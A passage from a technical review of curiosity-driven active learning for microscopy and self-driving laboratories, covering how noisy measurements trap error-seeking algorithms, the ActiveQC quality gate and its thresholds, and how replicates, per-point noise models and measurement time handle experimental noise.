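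To record a hysteresis loop, the microscope holds the tip at one spot and adds a steady voltage, which it raises and lowers in steps while measuring the vibration. The polarisation flips at one voltage on the way up and at another on the way down, so a plot of response against voltage forms a loop. The loop's width indicates how hard the material is to switch.

The Oak Ridge group mostly uses band excitation, which drives the tip at many frequencies at once and records a whole resonance peak at every voltage step. Software fits each peak with the equation of a simple harmonic oscillator, a mass on a spring with friction, and the fit gives the strength and phase of the response. The result is a loop of 256 values, which the group calls a spectrum.

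An image covers the whole area, but each spectrum covers only one spot, and taking many can permanently damage the tip or the sample. The group therefore trains a model on as few measured spectra as possible to predict the spectrum at any spot from a small square of the image around it.

A Gaussian process would suit this task badly. *Curiosity driven exploration to optimize structure–property learning in microscopy* (Vatsavai, Narasimha and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing Gaussian process methods cannot handle more than about ten correlated outputs, so the experimenter would have to reduce each spectrum to a single number and lose most of its features. Vatsavai, Narasimha and colleagues use neural networks and predicted error instead, so they lose a Gaussian process's built-in protection against noise.

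### The 2025 curiosity algorithm

Vatsavai and colleagues describe two versions of their algorithm. The second, which they also ran on a live microscope, works as follows:

1. The microscope scans the sample, and software cuts the image into patches of 11 by 11 pixels. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to describe each patch by a few numbers.
2. The microscope measures spectra at a few starting spots with very different descriptions. A poor choice here can leave the algorithm stuck, because the error predictor knows nothing about kinds of patches it has not seen.
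3. The base model learns to predict a spectrum from its patch.
4. The error predictor learns to predict the base model's squared error from the description of the patch. It trains on errors divided by their average, because the raw errors shrink too quickly for it to follow.
5. The microscope measures the unmeasured patch with the highest score, and the algorithm returns to step 3.

The score of patch j after n spectra is

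Aⱼ = (1 − e^(−λn)) Cⱼ + e^(−λn) Eⱼ

where Cⱼ is the predicted error and λ sets how fast the emphasis changes. The exploration reward Eⱼ is

Eⱼ = 1 / Σ (1 / |ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ|)

Here ℓ is the base model's internal description of a patch, and the sum runs over all measured patches i. A single measured patch that closely resembles j makes the sum very large and the reward almost zero.

The exploration reward contains no prediction errors, so noisy readings do not raise it directly. But its weight falls to 37% of its initial value after 1/λ spectra and to 5% after 3/λ. The algorithm therefore depends increasingly on predicted error late in a campaign, when noise is most likely to dominate.

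Vatsavai and colleagues tested the algorithm on recorded data from a film of lead titanate, a common ferroelectric. It began with 30 spectra and chose 170 more. They report that it reached a lower error than random sampling over 100 trials, although a figure caption in the same article gives the number of trials as 30. In an example run, the algorithm took most of its measurements at the domain walls, where the link between image and spectrum is complicated. By the end, the predicted error was lowest at the walls and highest inside the domains. The walls were not a trap, because their score fell as the model learned.

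A variant that also favored spots where the base model was uncertain did no better than random sampling overall, but it reduced the error at the ten hardest spots. It estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the prediction changes.

Vatsavai and colleagues also warn that the error at some spots may stay high however many spectra the microscope takes, for example where there is only noise. They suggest that a person could intervene, that the algorithm could make some choices at random, or that it could avoid patches similar to earlier ones once the error stops falling.

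At the end of the live run, the predicted error for the image-to-spectrum task was still concentrated in a few areas. The paper suggests that the model may have needed more measurements there, but an early trap would produce the same pattern.

### Adding noise to 30% of the data

For the 2026 test, Chowdhury and colleagues used another recorded dataset from lead titanate, taken on a 50-by-50 grid. Sliding a 16-by-16 window across the grid one pixel at a time gives 35 × 35 = 1,225 image patches, each paired with the spectrum at its centre. They added random noise to about 30% of the spectra, mostly in areas such as the top-right quadrant.

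Each algorithm began with 1% of the pairs, or about 12. Another 9% served for validation, and the remaining 90% formed the pool of candidates. At each step, the algorithm added a batch of about six pairs, so after 25 steps it had learned from roughly 150 or 160 spectra. The test compared four strategies:

- **Random choice** ignores both error and quality.
- **Curiosity** uses an error predictor, as in the 2025 study.
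- **Multitask curiosity** also trains the base model to reconstruct its own input, which should make its internal descriptions less sensitive to noise.
- **ActiveQC**, the new method, adds a quality gate, a rule that excludes spots where it expects bad spectra.

The table gives the mean squared error after 25 steps, averaged over 30 trials, with the standard error of that average.

| Strategy | Image to spectrum | Spectrum to image |
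|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0355 ± 0.0005 | 0.0256 ± 0.0003 |
| Curiosity | 0.0394 ± 0.0009 | 0.0298 ± 0.0006 |
| Multitask curiosity | 0.0365 ± 0.0006 | 0.0311 ± 0.0005 |
| ActiveQC | 0.0307 ± 0.0006 | 0.0208 ± 0.0004 |

In the image-to-spectrum task, curiosity ended 11% worse than random choice, and ActiveQC ended 14% better. Judging from the sampling records, the likely cause was how often each method chose noisy spectra. Curiosity reduced the error at first, but the noisy share of its training set kept growing and its progress soon stalled. Under random choice, the noisy share stayed roughly constant. ActiveQC picked a few noisy spectra at the start and then avoided them.

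Because this was a replay of recorded data, no algorithm could choose the same spot twice. The trap was therefore a region rather than a single spot, and its roughly 370 noisy spots were enough to use up the whole budget.

### Noise in the target and noise in the input

In the image-to-spectrum task, the model predicts the noisy spectra themselves. If the clean signal has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 4, the average squared error at a noisy spot cannot fall below 4.

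In the reverse task, the model predicts a patch of 4 by 4 pixels from a spectrum. The image patches are clean, but 30% of the input spectra are noisy. Noise in the input hides information, so at worst the model can only guess the average patch. If a single number represents both the spectrum and the patch, with the same variances as before, the best possible error at a noisy spot is 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, and it stays below 1 however strong the noise becomes. An error of 0.8 is still far larger than the error at a clean spot the model has learned, so an error-seeking algorithm prefers the noisy spot.

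Noisy inputs also worsen predictions on clean inputs. In the same example, a straight-line fit to clean data has a slope of 1. If 30% of the inputs are noisy and the fit has no information about which ones, the slope shrinks to 0.45 and the squared error on clean inputs is 0.30. If curiosity raises the noisy share to 60%, the slope falls to 0.29 and the error rises to 0.50. Collecting more data with the same mixture does not help, whereas random noise in the targets averages out in a large enough dataset.

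A neural network can do better than a straight line, because noisy spectra look different from clean ones. Chowdhury and colleagues say that their network suppresses part of the input noise and that noise has a noticeably milder effect in the reverse task. Their final errors give only limited support for a milder effect, because curiosity ended 16% worse than random choice in the reverse task, a larger gap than in the image-to-spectrum task.

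The results for multitask curiosity fit this account. Learning to reconstruct the input helps a little when the input is a clean image, reducing the error from 0.0394 to 0.0365. But when the input is a noisy spectrum, the network learns to reproduce noise, and multitask curiosity ranks last of the four strategies.

The reverse test also differs from a live experiment because the candidates' spectra are already on file, and the algorithms use them in ranking the candidates. Vatsavai and colleagues point out that on a live microscope, the spectrum of an unmeasured spot is not available.

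### How the quality gate works

ActiveQC judges a spectrum by how well the harmonic-oscillator equation fits it. At each step of the steady voltage, the software fits the resonance peak with

H(ω) = A e^(iφ) ω₀² / (ω² − iωω₀/Q − ω₀²)

where ω is the driving frequency, A the strength of the response, φ its phase, ω₀ the resonance frequency and Q the sharpness of the peak. The quality of the fit is

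R² = 1 − Σ(observed − fitted)² / Σ(observed − mean)²

R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than a flat line. The spectrum's quality score q is the average R² over all the voltage steps. If the equation is right and only random noise disturbs the peak, R² is roughly S/(S + N), where S is the variance of the signal along the peak and N is the variance of the noise.

A Gaussian process then learns how q varies with position on the sample, which gives a predicted quality for every unmeasured spot. If this prediction is below a threshold τ, the spot's score is set to zero. Otherwise the score is

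s = 0.90 × predicted error + 0.05 × distance + 0.05 × representativeness

Distance is how much the patch differs from those already measured, and representativeness is how closely it resembles the rest of the pool. In the main test, the threshold τ was 0.30, so a spectrum passed if its noise variance was less than about 2.3 times its signal variance.

Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test with five other thresholds. The table shows the errors after 25 steps.

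| Threshold τ | Image to spectrum | Spectrum to image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0328 | 0.0249 |
| 0.22 | 0.0297 | 0.0196 |
| 0.30 (main test) | 0.0307 | 0.0208 |
| 0.42 | 0.0292 | 0.0214 |
| 0.62 | 0.0318 | 0.0259 |
| 0.82 | 0.0473 | 0.0506 |

The method works well between 0.22 and 0.42. At 0.62, it no longer beats random choice in the reverse task. At 0.82, it does worse than ungated curiosity in both tasks, and its error in the reverse task is twice that of random choice. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that such a strict gate also removes useful, high-quality candidates and leaves too little variety.

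A likely mechanism is that a Gaussian process predicts roughly the average quality of its data for areas far from any measurement. If clean spectra have a quality of 0.95, noisy ones have 0.05, and 30% are noisy, that average is 0.68. A threshold of 0.62 would therefore let the microscope measure in unexplored areas, while a threshold of 0.82 would restrict it to areas near spots that have already produced good spectra.

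The loosest threshold, 0.02, excludes only the most severely degraded spectra, yet it lowers the image-to-spectrum error to 0.0328. This reduction is three-quarters of the improvement from ungated curiosity to the main version of ActiveQC. Either removing the worst spectra provides most of the benefit, or some of the improvement comes from the distance and representativeness terms, which the plain curiosity strategy lacks. A run with those terms and no gate would distinguish between the two explanations.

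### How far the result carries

The test is good evidence that an error-seeking algorithm can do worse than random choice on real microscope images. The gap is several times the standard error and appears in both tasks. But all 30 trials used one dataset from one material, and neighbouring patches share 15 of their 16 rows or columns. The statistics therefore show only that the result holds for different starting spectra, and it may not hold for other samples.

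The noise was artificial, and its layout suited the gate. It covered connected areas, so a few bad spectra were enough to predict where the others would be. A map based on position could not predict noise at isolated spots. It also could not represent a worn tip, which degrades every later spectrum wherever the microscope takes it.

Chowdhury and colleagues scored the models only on clean samples. This is reasonable, since no model should have to predict random noise, but it means the scores did not penalize ignoring the noisy areas. In a real experiment, the material in those areas might be just as interesting as the rest, and a laboratory might prefer to clean the tip and measure it again.

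The scoring also favours the gate over random choice, which spent about 30% of its budget on areas that did not count. None of the four strategies combined random choice with the same gate, which would have been a fairer baseline and would have shown whether curiosity adds anything once the bad spectra are gone.

The live runs are too limited to establish the claim, made in a review by Narasimha and colleagues, that gating enables robust autonomous learning even with experimental noise. In the latest version of the study, Chowdhury and colleagues ran ActiveQC for ten steps on each of three regions of lead titanate film and compared it only with random choice. The selected spots clustered near domain walls, as one would hope. But the true spectra of the unmeasured spots were unknown, so the runs could not show which method had learned the material better.

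An expert also set the threshold, and in the live runs could change it at every step. In the replay, the 30% of bad spectra were known in advance and the final error could be used to check the threshold, but neither is available in a live experiment. An earlier version of the study describes a run on bismuth ferrite, another ferroelectric, in which the threshold was 0.9936 at one step and 0.75 at the next. The stricter value blocked parts of the film, while the looser one blocked almost nothing.

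In *Active oversight and quality control* (2025), Oak Ridge researchers Harris, Vasudevan and Liu describe another way to build human judgement into quality control. Their method for optimising laboratories lets a person step in when results are unexpected. They tried it on synthetic data and on data from an automated system that grows thin films with a pulsed laser.

A high quality score does not guarantee a correct measurement either. According to *Dynamics of Null and Electrostatic Blind Spots for Quantitative Piezoresponse Force Microscopy*, electrostatic forces also move the cantilever, and this motion can be hard to distinguish from a real piezoelectric response. It can produce a clean resonance peak, which would pass the gate. Gruverman, Alexe and Meier (2019) discuss why these data are difficult to interpret correctly in *Piezoresponse force microscopy and nanoferroic phenomena*,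 and Vasudevan, Balke and colleagues (2017) examine why so many materials seem ferroelectric at the nanoscale in *Ferroelectric or non-ferroelectric*.

### When a real response fails the gate

The gate can also exclude real behaviour, for example when the response is weak. According to *Effect of the Intrinsic Width on the Piezoelectric Force Microscopy* (2008), a theoretical study, the vertical response is zero at the centre of a domain wall and grows to its full value with distance from it. If the signal variance inside a domain is nine times the noise variance, R² is 0.90. If the response near a wall is one-fifth as strong, the signal variance falls to 0.36 times the noise variance and R² to 0.26, below the threshold of 0.30. The gate would then exclude the spectrum even though the instrument is working normally and the weak signal comes from the material's structure.

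This overstates the problem for a full hysteresis loop, because the steady voltage can switch the material under the tip and strengthen the response at many of the steps. The live runs on lead titanate also kept many spots near walls. The run on bismuth ferrite is more worrying because, even though measurement noise was low, the tenth of the spectra with the best quality scores had larger loops and reacted more strongly to voltage than the worst tenth. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret this as the gate favouring measurements of higher physical fidelity, but the gate could equally be favouring places where the material responds strongly.

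A strong response may fail too, if it does not follow the oscillator equation. The simple model is

m ü + γ u̇ + k u = f sin(ωt)

where u is the displacement, m the mass, γ the friction, k the stiffness of the spring and f the driving force. A Duffing oscillator has an additional term λu³, so its spring becomes stiffer or softer as it stretches. As the vibration grows, the resonance peak leans to one side, and the simple model no longer fits it well.

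Suppose a small area of a film behaves this way, noise is negligible, and the best simple fit leaves 5% of the variation unexplained, giving a quality score of 0.95. The spectrum would pass a threshold of 0.30 or 0.75 but fail one of 0.9936, which allows only 0.64% of the variation to be unexplained.

Under the strict threshold, the first spectrum from the area lowers the predicted quality of everything around it. The base model predicts this unfamiliar response badly, so the predicted error there is high. Curiosity alone would send the microscope back, but the gate sets the score to zero. In the live runs, the software also dropped spectra from the training set once the quality map put them below the threshold. Removing the hardest example lowers the model's average training error, so the algorithm seems to improve even though it is missing the discovery.

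The mistake then tends to persist, because the gate keeps the microscope from taking more spectra in the area, and those spectra could correct the quality map. In contrast, repeat visits correct the learned noise floor of Bhaskara and Wang, though they risk wasting measurements.

It makes sense to keep such a spectrum out of the training data because the 256 values come from the same oscillator fit. If the fit is wrong, the loop may be wrong too, even though the response is real. But that is no reason to stop measuring the area. The gate uses one threshold both to exclude spectra and to stop measurement, and a laboratory could separate the two decisions.

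One way to tell unusual material behaviour from noise is to fit a second model before rejecting a spectrum. *Bayesian inference in band excitation Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2020) describes how to fit both the simple and the Duffing oscillator to this kind of data and determine which model the data support. If the Duffing model explains a leaning peak well, the material, not noise, caused the poor first fit. This check only prevents the rejection of spectra whose behaviour is covered by one of the chosen models.

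For anything else, the microscope has to return to the excluded spots. A search for unusual responses, such as Oak Ridge's INS²ANE method, might do this automatically. Vatsavai and colleagues suggest trying a more advanced kind of spectroscopy where the error stays high despite repeated measurements. The bismuth ferrite run took ten new spectra per step, so reserving one for the excluded spot with the highest predicted error would use a tenth of the new measurements.

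## Replicates and noise models: learning how noisy each condition is

Several of the curiosity scores that resist noise work only if the model has the right noise variance, σ²(x). A laboratory can learn it by repeating measurements, fitting a model to the scatter in its data, or both.

Many laboratories start with the cruder assumption that noise has the same variance under every condition. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* introduces noise this way, and Qin and colleagues' dye laboratory used a constant variance too. *Bgolearn* (2026), a software package for materials discovery, offers users who don't know their noise level a rule for setting it, which is to take one-tenth of the standard deviation of all the training results. The rule needs no repeats, but it measures how much results differ between recipes, not how much repeated readings scatter. If the absorbances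 in a dye campaign had a standard deviation of 0.8 OD, the rule would set the noise to 0.08 OD, even if repeated readings differed by only 0.02 OD.

### What a repeat measures

The scatter of a mean of n independent readings, σ/√n, is its standard error. Whether the readings are independent depends on what the laboratory repeats. A technical replicate re-measures the same sample, while an independent replicate prepares the sample afresh. If a laboratory prepares m samples of a recipe and reads each one n times, then

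standard error² = σ²(preparation) / m + σ²(reading) / (m n)

Suppose that imperfect pipetting makes fresh wells of one dye mixture vary with a standard deviation of 0.04 OD, and that repeated readings of a single well vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 OD. Reading one well ten times gives a standard error of 0.040 OD. Reading two wells once each lowers it to 0.032 OD, and reading ten wells once each lowers it to 0.014 OD.

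Treating the ten readings of one well as independent is dangerous because σ/√n then gives a standard error of 0.006 OD. A surrogate model fitted to these data would put the next reading within about 0.02 OD of its prediction. If the robot then prepared a fresh well, the reading would typically miss by 0.06 OD, so a score based on surprise would rank the recipe highly although nothing about it had changed.

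Independent replicates remove most flukes. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 inactive conditions and flags every reading more than two standard deviations above the inactive average. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 23 conditions (2.3%) will exceed that threshold by chance. Retesting each of them once, independently and at the same threshold, leaves about 0.5 false positives on average. This takes about 1,023 measurements, whereas measuring every condition twice would take 2,000.

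A curiosity score usually counts low readings as surprising too, so it would flag about 46 conditions, of which about one would repeat in the same direction. Technical replicates filter out less of this noise. If half of the noise variance comes from the sample, and the laboratory re-measures the 23 flagged samples instead of preparing new ones, about four will pass again. An error that recurs in every replicate would pass every time.

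The retest also gives a less biased estimate of a condition's value. The first readings of the 23 flagged conditions average 2.4 standard deviations above the truth, because the laboratory picked them for being high, while their retests match the truth on average. But requiring a second pass also rejects more real effects. A condition whose true value lies three standard deviations above the inactive average has an 84% chance of passing once and a 71% chance of passing twice.

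### Giving each point its own noise variance

The 1996 paper *Active Learning with Statistical Models* already divides expected error into noise, bias and variance. It assumes the bias is small and chooses data to reduce the variance. The noise still affects that choice because it determines how much each reading reduces the variance.

An ordinary Gaussian process uses the same noise variance σ² for every reading. Giving each reading its own requires only a small change to the formula for the reducible variance:

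v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + R)⁻¹ k(x)

The matrix R replaces σ²I. Its diagonal lists the noise variance of each measurement, and its other entries are zero if the errors are independent. The calculation takes no longer than before.

The new matrix also changes the model's estimate of the true value, because precise readings now count for more. Suppose one reading of a recipe is 1.00 with a noise variance of 0.01, and another is 1.30 with a variance of 0.09. A model with a weak prior would estimate about 1.03. With a single noise level for both readings, it would estimate 1.15.

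The choice of experiments can reverse as well. In the earlier example, ten readings of each condition left a reducible variance of 0.024 at the quiet condition A and 0.154 at the noisy condition B. A model that used their average noise variance of 2.125 for both would instead give 0.175 for A and 0.115 for B. A laboratory that measures where reducible variance is largest would then measure A again, which it already knows well.

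An X-ray experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, published in 2020, used separate noise variances. The sample was a thin film of gold nanorods coated with polystyrene. It was spread by a blade that sped up along one direction, on glass whose surface chemistry changed gradually along the other, so each position on the film had a different combination of blade speed and surface chemistry. The beamline took a ten-second exposure at a chosen spot, and software fitted the scattering pattern to estimate quantities such as the size of the ordered regions. The software then passed each fitted value and the variance of the fit to the Gaussian process.

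For the first four hours, or roughly 460 measurements, the algorithm chose the spots where the model was most uncertain about three of these quantities. For the next eleven hours, it also favoured spots where the nanorods were well aligned. Within the first few hours it had found a highly ordered band, where the film was a single layer thick.

The team then examined a fourth quantity, the position of the scattering peak, which had not guided the experiment. They calculated how an uncertainty-seeking algorithm would have ranked spots to measure with and without the noise variances. Areas with poor data ranked high only when the variances were included. The team calls this a significant advantage, because poor data need support from further measurements.

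But this is the same preference that led to 93 of 100 readings being taken in condition B. It suits a laboratory whose goal is an equally precise map everywhere, while a laboratory that chose measurements by information gain would take fewer in the noisy areas. A better noise model therefore does not by itself keep a laboratory away from noise, because the score determines how the laboratory uses the model.

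The gain in accuracy was easier to show in a simulation, where the true answer was known. The team simulated 500 measurements of how fast nanoparticles diffuse in a mixture of water and glycerol, with noise equal to 2% of the true value. They compared a model without noise, one with constant noise and one with a separate noise variance for each point. The error fell fastest with separate variances. The team did not run a matching comparison on the real film, which would have required several complete campaigns.

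Taking the noise variance from the fit requires no repeats, but it captures only the scatter within one exposure. It doesn't measure how much two films made to the same recipe would differ.

### Learning the noise from scattered data

When the instrument supplies no variances, the model has to learn them. Griffiths, Aldrick and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness to Aleatoric Uncertainty with Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation*, used a method that needs no exact repeats:

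1. Fit an ordinary Gaussian process to the results.
2. Estimate the noise at each measured point from the squared distance between the reading and the fit, and take the logarithm.
3. Fit a second Gaussian process to these logarithms, so that it can predict the noise anywhere.
4. Refit the first model with the predicted noise, and go back to step 2.

Neighbouring points serve as approximate replicates, which saves measurements but can confuse noise with structure. If a smooth model misses a sharp phase boundary, the readings near the boundary will lie far from the fit, and the second model will predict high noise there. Repeated readings of one recipe avoid this problem, because the shape of q(x) cannot make them differ. A few true replicates near a suspiciously noisy place would show whether the noise is real.

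Griffiths and colleagues combined the noise model with two acquisition functions. One multiplies expected improvement by

1 − γ / √(v/σ² + γ²)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor depends on the same ratio v/σ² as information gain. With γ set to 1, it starts at 0.55 for condition A and 0.03 for condition B. Where the model knows little compared with the noise, the factor approaches 1 and the penalty disappears.

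The other function subtracts a multiple of the noise's standard deviation from expected improvement. It penalises a noisy condition even if the model has almost no data on it, so it behaves like a soft quality gate and may keep a laboratory away from conditions it has never properly examined.

They tested both methods on two mathematical functions, a dataset on phosphorus in soil, and FreeSolv, a dataset of how readily 642 molecules dissolve in water. Both methods did better than random sampling and than the versions that assumed constant noise. The advantage was large on a mathematical function with severe noise and very small on FreeSolv, where the noise was weak. The FreeSolv test also used only five random starts, compared with 50 for the others.

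All four tests scored the algorithms on a combination of a good result and low noise, so they show that the method finds reliable recipes but not that it learns a material's behaviour faster. Griffiths and colleagues also mention a reason to search for noise. Supposedly identical perovskite solar cells vary a great deal, so a recipe with a large spread may occasionally produce an exceptional cell, which makes it worth repeating if synthesis is cheap. This only works if the cells themselves differ, because noise from the instrument would only make an ordinary cell look exceptional.

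*CAAL* lists later methods that use noise estimates to avoid noisy regions, add limits on confidence or pursue only reducible uncertainty. It criticizes these methods for using the signals separately, without weighing how informative a measurement could be against how noisy it will be.

### How few replicates can measure a variance

Replicates estimate a variance much less precisely than a mean. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from n replicates is √(2/(n − 1)). The last column of the table shows the range that contains 95% of standard deviation estimates when the true value is 1.

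| Replicates | Relative standard error of the variance | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141% | 0.03 to 2.24 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.16 to 1.92 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.35 to 1.67 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.55 to 1.45 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.74 to 1.26 |

Two readings alone are almost useless for estimating how noisy a condition is. About a quarter of the time, they happen to be so close that the estimated variance is less than one-tenth of the true value. If a score used this estimate directly, a noisy condition would be treated as precise, and the next ordinary reading would look like a discovery. Five replicates usually give the standard deviation to within a factor of about two, which is enough to distinguish condition B from condition A, whose standard deviation is four times smaller.

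Pairs become useful when the laboratory pools them. Measuring 20 equally noisy conditions twice each takes 20 extra measurements and determines the variance as well as 21 replicates of one condition would. The pairs also show whether the noise seems to grow with the reading or with some ingredient. If the noise varies smoothly, a second Gaussian process can pool the pairs to map the noise across conditions.

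Dai, Nguyen and colleagues used this approach in *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design* (2023). Their method requires at least two replicates of every condition, and they raised the minimum to five for a noisy plant-growth experiment. A Gaussian process then learns the noise variance from the estimates these replicates provide. The method uses an upper bound on the predicted variance to decide how many replicates to run, so a condition whose noise is poorly known gets more of them.

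### When a repeat is worth more than a new condition

A laboratory that wants to map a whole space should usually move on. Suppose that every untried condition has a reducible variance v, that all conditions have the same noise variance σ², and that a reading of one carries no information about the others. The first reading of a condition reduces its uncertainty by v²/(v + σ²), and the second reduces it by less. A second reading is the better purchase only if

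cost of a new condition / cost of a repeat > 1 + 2v/σ²

With v equal to 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, a new condition has to cost more than nine times as much as a repeat for the repeat to be the better choice. With a noise variance of 4, the threshold falls to 1.5 times. The right-hand side never falls below 1, so if the costs are equal, a new condition is always worth more by this measure, however noisy the readings. It is worth even more if similar recipes give similar results, because a new recipe close to an old one then gives information about both.

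The calculation leaves out several reasons to repeat. It assumes the noise variance is known, but a laboratory may not know it without replicates. It also gives equal weight to knowledge about every condition, but a laboratory that has to pick a winner, or decide whether one strange result is real, needs to know a few conditions very well. *Replication or exploration?* (2017) addresses the choice between repeating and exploring for noisy computer simulations.

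Dai and colleagues studied the choice for optimising laboratories that run many experiments at once. In each round, their method draws a plausible function from the model and selects the condition where that function is highest. It then gives the condition

n = σ²(x) / R²

replicates, rounded up, and continues until it has used the round's budget of B experiments. Every average that reaches the model therefore has a noise variance of at most R². Their analysis recommends an R² of σ²max(√B + 1)/(B − 1), where σ²max is the largest noise variance in the space. With 16 experiments per round, the noisiest condition would get three replicates, and with 100 it would get nine.

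In practice, they needed more replicates. They multiplied R² by 0.2 or 0.3 in their tests, and 0.3 nearly always worked best. With 0.3 and 50 experiments per round, the noisiest condition would get 21 replicates instead of the recommended seven. They also limited any condition to half of the budget during the first half of the campaign, so that the search would not use too many replicates on poor conditions before exploring others.

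On a simulated function with 50 experiments per round, five replicates of every condition led to faster early progress than 20 replicates but worse final results. A single reading of each condition did much worse than either, and the adaptive method did best. It kept its advantage in a simulation of plant growth that Dai and colleagues had built from laboratory measurements of plants, where it adjusted acidity and ammonium to maximise leaf area.

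The poor result for single readings need not contradict the rule above, because the goals differ. The search had to name its best condition, and its main method was to pick the one with the highest average, which favours lucky single readings. That method probably doesn't fully explain the poor result, because Dai and colleagues found consistent results with a more cautious one.

*Batched Bayesian Optimization for Drug Design in Noisy Environments* (Bellamy, Abdel Rehim and colleagues, 2022) tested a more selective approach to repeats in drug screening. The task was to find the most active 10% of the molecules in a dataset. The algorithm began with 100 random molecules and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. It then chose 100 more molecules at a time until the number of measurements reached half the number of molecules in the dataset.

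If the model predicted that a molecule was active but the reading fell below the threshold, the laboratory tested the molecule once more. Each retest replaced one new molecule in the next batch, which kept the comparison with a search without retests fair. Bellamy and colleagues ran this retest policy on a simulated dataset, 288 datasets from the drug database ChEMBL and two from the database PubChem, adding artificial noise at five levels.

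At the second-highest noise level, about 40% of the active molecules tested in the search appeared inactive. Retesting each of these once would recover 60% of them, raising the maximum share of active molecules correctly identified from 60% to 84%. The actual gain was smaller because the model did not identify every missed molecule.

On the simulated data, retests made no difference in the first few batches but helped increasingly after that. As the search used up the easy discoveries, retesting a promising molecule that had failed became more useful than testing a new one. On the ChEMBL data, retests improved results more often as the noise or the length of the campaign increased, but they were wasted when no noise was added. On the PubChem data, they made no difference because the search was still finding active molecules at the end, so testing new ones remained just as useful.

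The policy also depends on a suitable threshold. When Bellamy and colleagues looked for the top 1% instead of the top 10%, the model rarely predicted a value high enough to trigger a retest, and most of the benefit disappeared. The benefit returned when they added one-tenth of the model's uncertainty to the prediction.

This policy is close to a curiosity rule, since it retests a molecule only when the model and the measurement disagree. It does not become a trap because each molecule gets only one retest. As a general method, it has two weaknesses. It gives inactive molecules that the model wrongly favours a second chance to read as active, and the count of correct discoveries does not penalise these false positives. It also treats both readings as equally valid training data, although the laboratory repeats a test only when the first reading is low, so the average of the two tends to be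 too low.

A laboratory that explores could do the opposite and retest any surprising result before using it to choose the next experiment. The screening example suggests that only a few per cent of ordinary readings would need a second measurement. Retests are also more useful late in a campaign, when the remaining surprises are more likely to be noise.

### Measuring for longer

Many instruments can reduce noise by collecting a signal for longer instead of repeating the measurement. Slautin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Measurements with noise*, let the algorithm choose the measurement time as well as the place. Their noise model has two parts:

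noise(t) = A₁/√t + A₀

The first part shrinks with time, just as a standard error shrinks with more readings. The second is a floor that no amount of time removes. An algorithm that only wants less uncertainty would always choose the longest time available, so Slautin and colleagues added a reward that charges for it:

reward = −a t² − b × noise(t)

In their simulation, A₁ was 2, A₀ was 0.1, a was 0.1 and b was 2. The reward is then highest at about 2.5 units of time, where the noise is 1.36. Measuring four times as long would reduce the noise to 0.73, but the penalty for time would outweigh the improvement.

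The simulated laboratory took 30 repeats at each point until it had estimated how noise depends on time. In more than 90% of runs, it settled on a suitable time within ten steps. Five repeats per point also worked, but the search then needed more steps. This approach needs fewer repeats than one might expect from the table of replicates, because the model pools all its points to estimate only two numbers.

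Slautin and colleagues then ran the method on a piezoresponse force microscope, measuring along a 35-micrometre line across the domains of a lead titanate crystal. The algorithm chose each spot by model uncertainty and estimated the noise from the fit to the resonance peak. After 11 steps, it settled on 0.41 seconds per spectrum, and the measured profile closely followed the shape of an independent scan. This duration depends on the chosen values of a and b, so another laboratory would have to decide for itself how heavily to weight measurement time.

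The method assumes that noise is the same everywhere, but curiosity traps arise mostly where noise is uneven. Extending the method to uneven noise would show directly how many extra hours of measurement a noisy condition needs. However, a longer measurement, like a technical replicate, cannot show how much fresh samples differ.

### When biological replicates disagree

Living cells vary more than dyes or crystals. *Making AI useful in the lab*, a blog post by a member of the RECOVER project, describes how this variation disrupted a plan for active learning, in which a model chooses its own training data. The project began in 2020 to find pairs of drugs that work better together than separately. The team planned to train several neural networks on slightly different versions of the data and test the drug pairs for which their predictions differed most.

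During early work with cancer cells, however, the team could run the same experiment three times and get three similar but different answers. They had no clear way to handle the replicates. The author began to doubt the aim of reducing model uncertainty, because an uncertain prediction may be correct if the biology itself is noisy.

This partly confuses the two kinds of uncertainty, since disagreement among the networks should in principle reflect only the reducible kind. But with few replicates and unstable cells, the disagreement shrinks slowly, and networks trained on different noisy samples disagree partly because of the noise. The team could not easily tell how much of the disagreement more data would remove.

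With little time available, they changed the search's goal from improving the model's predictions to finding strong synergy, meaning that two drugs together kill more cells than their separate effects would predict. *RECOVER identifies synergistic drug combinations in vitro through sequential model optimization* (Bertin, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports that they tested about 5% of 2,916 possible pairs on breast cancer cells in five rounds. In each of the last two rounds, 20 to 30% of the pairs had a synergy score above 40. In an earlier public screen on the same type of cell, no drug had reached that score in more than 12% of its pairs.

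The model still predicted badly. At first it did worse than guessing the average, and by the end it had only a little predictive power. Bertin and colleagues say that experimental noise limits the accuracy any model could reach on such data. They also conclude that a search for strong synergy does not need an accurate model. That is fair for a search with a target, but a laboratory that wants to understand the biology does need one.

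The new goal helped the team avoid one way of chasing noise but raised the risk of false best results. A pair's synergy score is the highest value in its six-by-six grid of tested dose combinations. With that many independent noisy values, the highest will be about two standard deviations above zero even if there is no synergy.

The blog post also describes a later method that avoids estimating the noise. It compares the model's error in two successive rounds, which cancels noise that stays the same, and directs the third round to places where the error fell. This is a form of learning progress for experiments in large batches. The comparison does not cancel a shift that affects only one round.

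A reader commenting on the post points out that biology experiments themselves need debugging, and that replicates often give the first sign that something has gone wrong. The formulas leave this out. When three runs disagree, a laboratory may learn more by finding out why than by adding the variance to its model.

### Reporting precision

Other researchers can better judge a laboratory's discoveries if they know how closely its repeated experiments agree. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, recommend that every self-driving laboratory report its experimental precision, along with metrics such as speed and material use. They define precision as the standard deviation of unbiased replicates of one condition.

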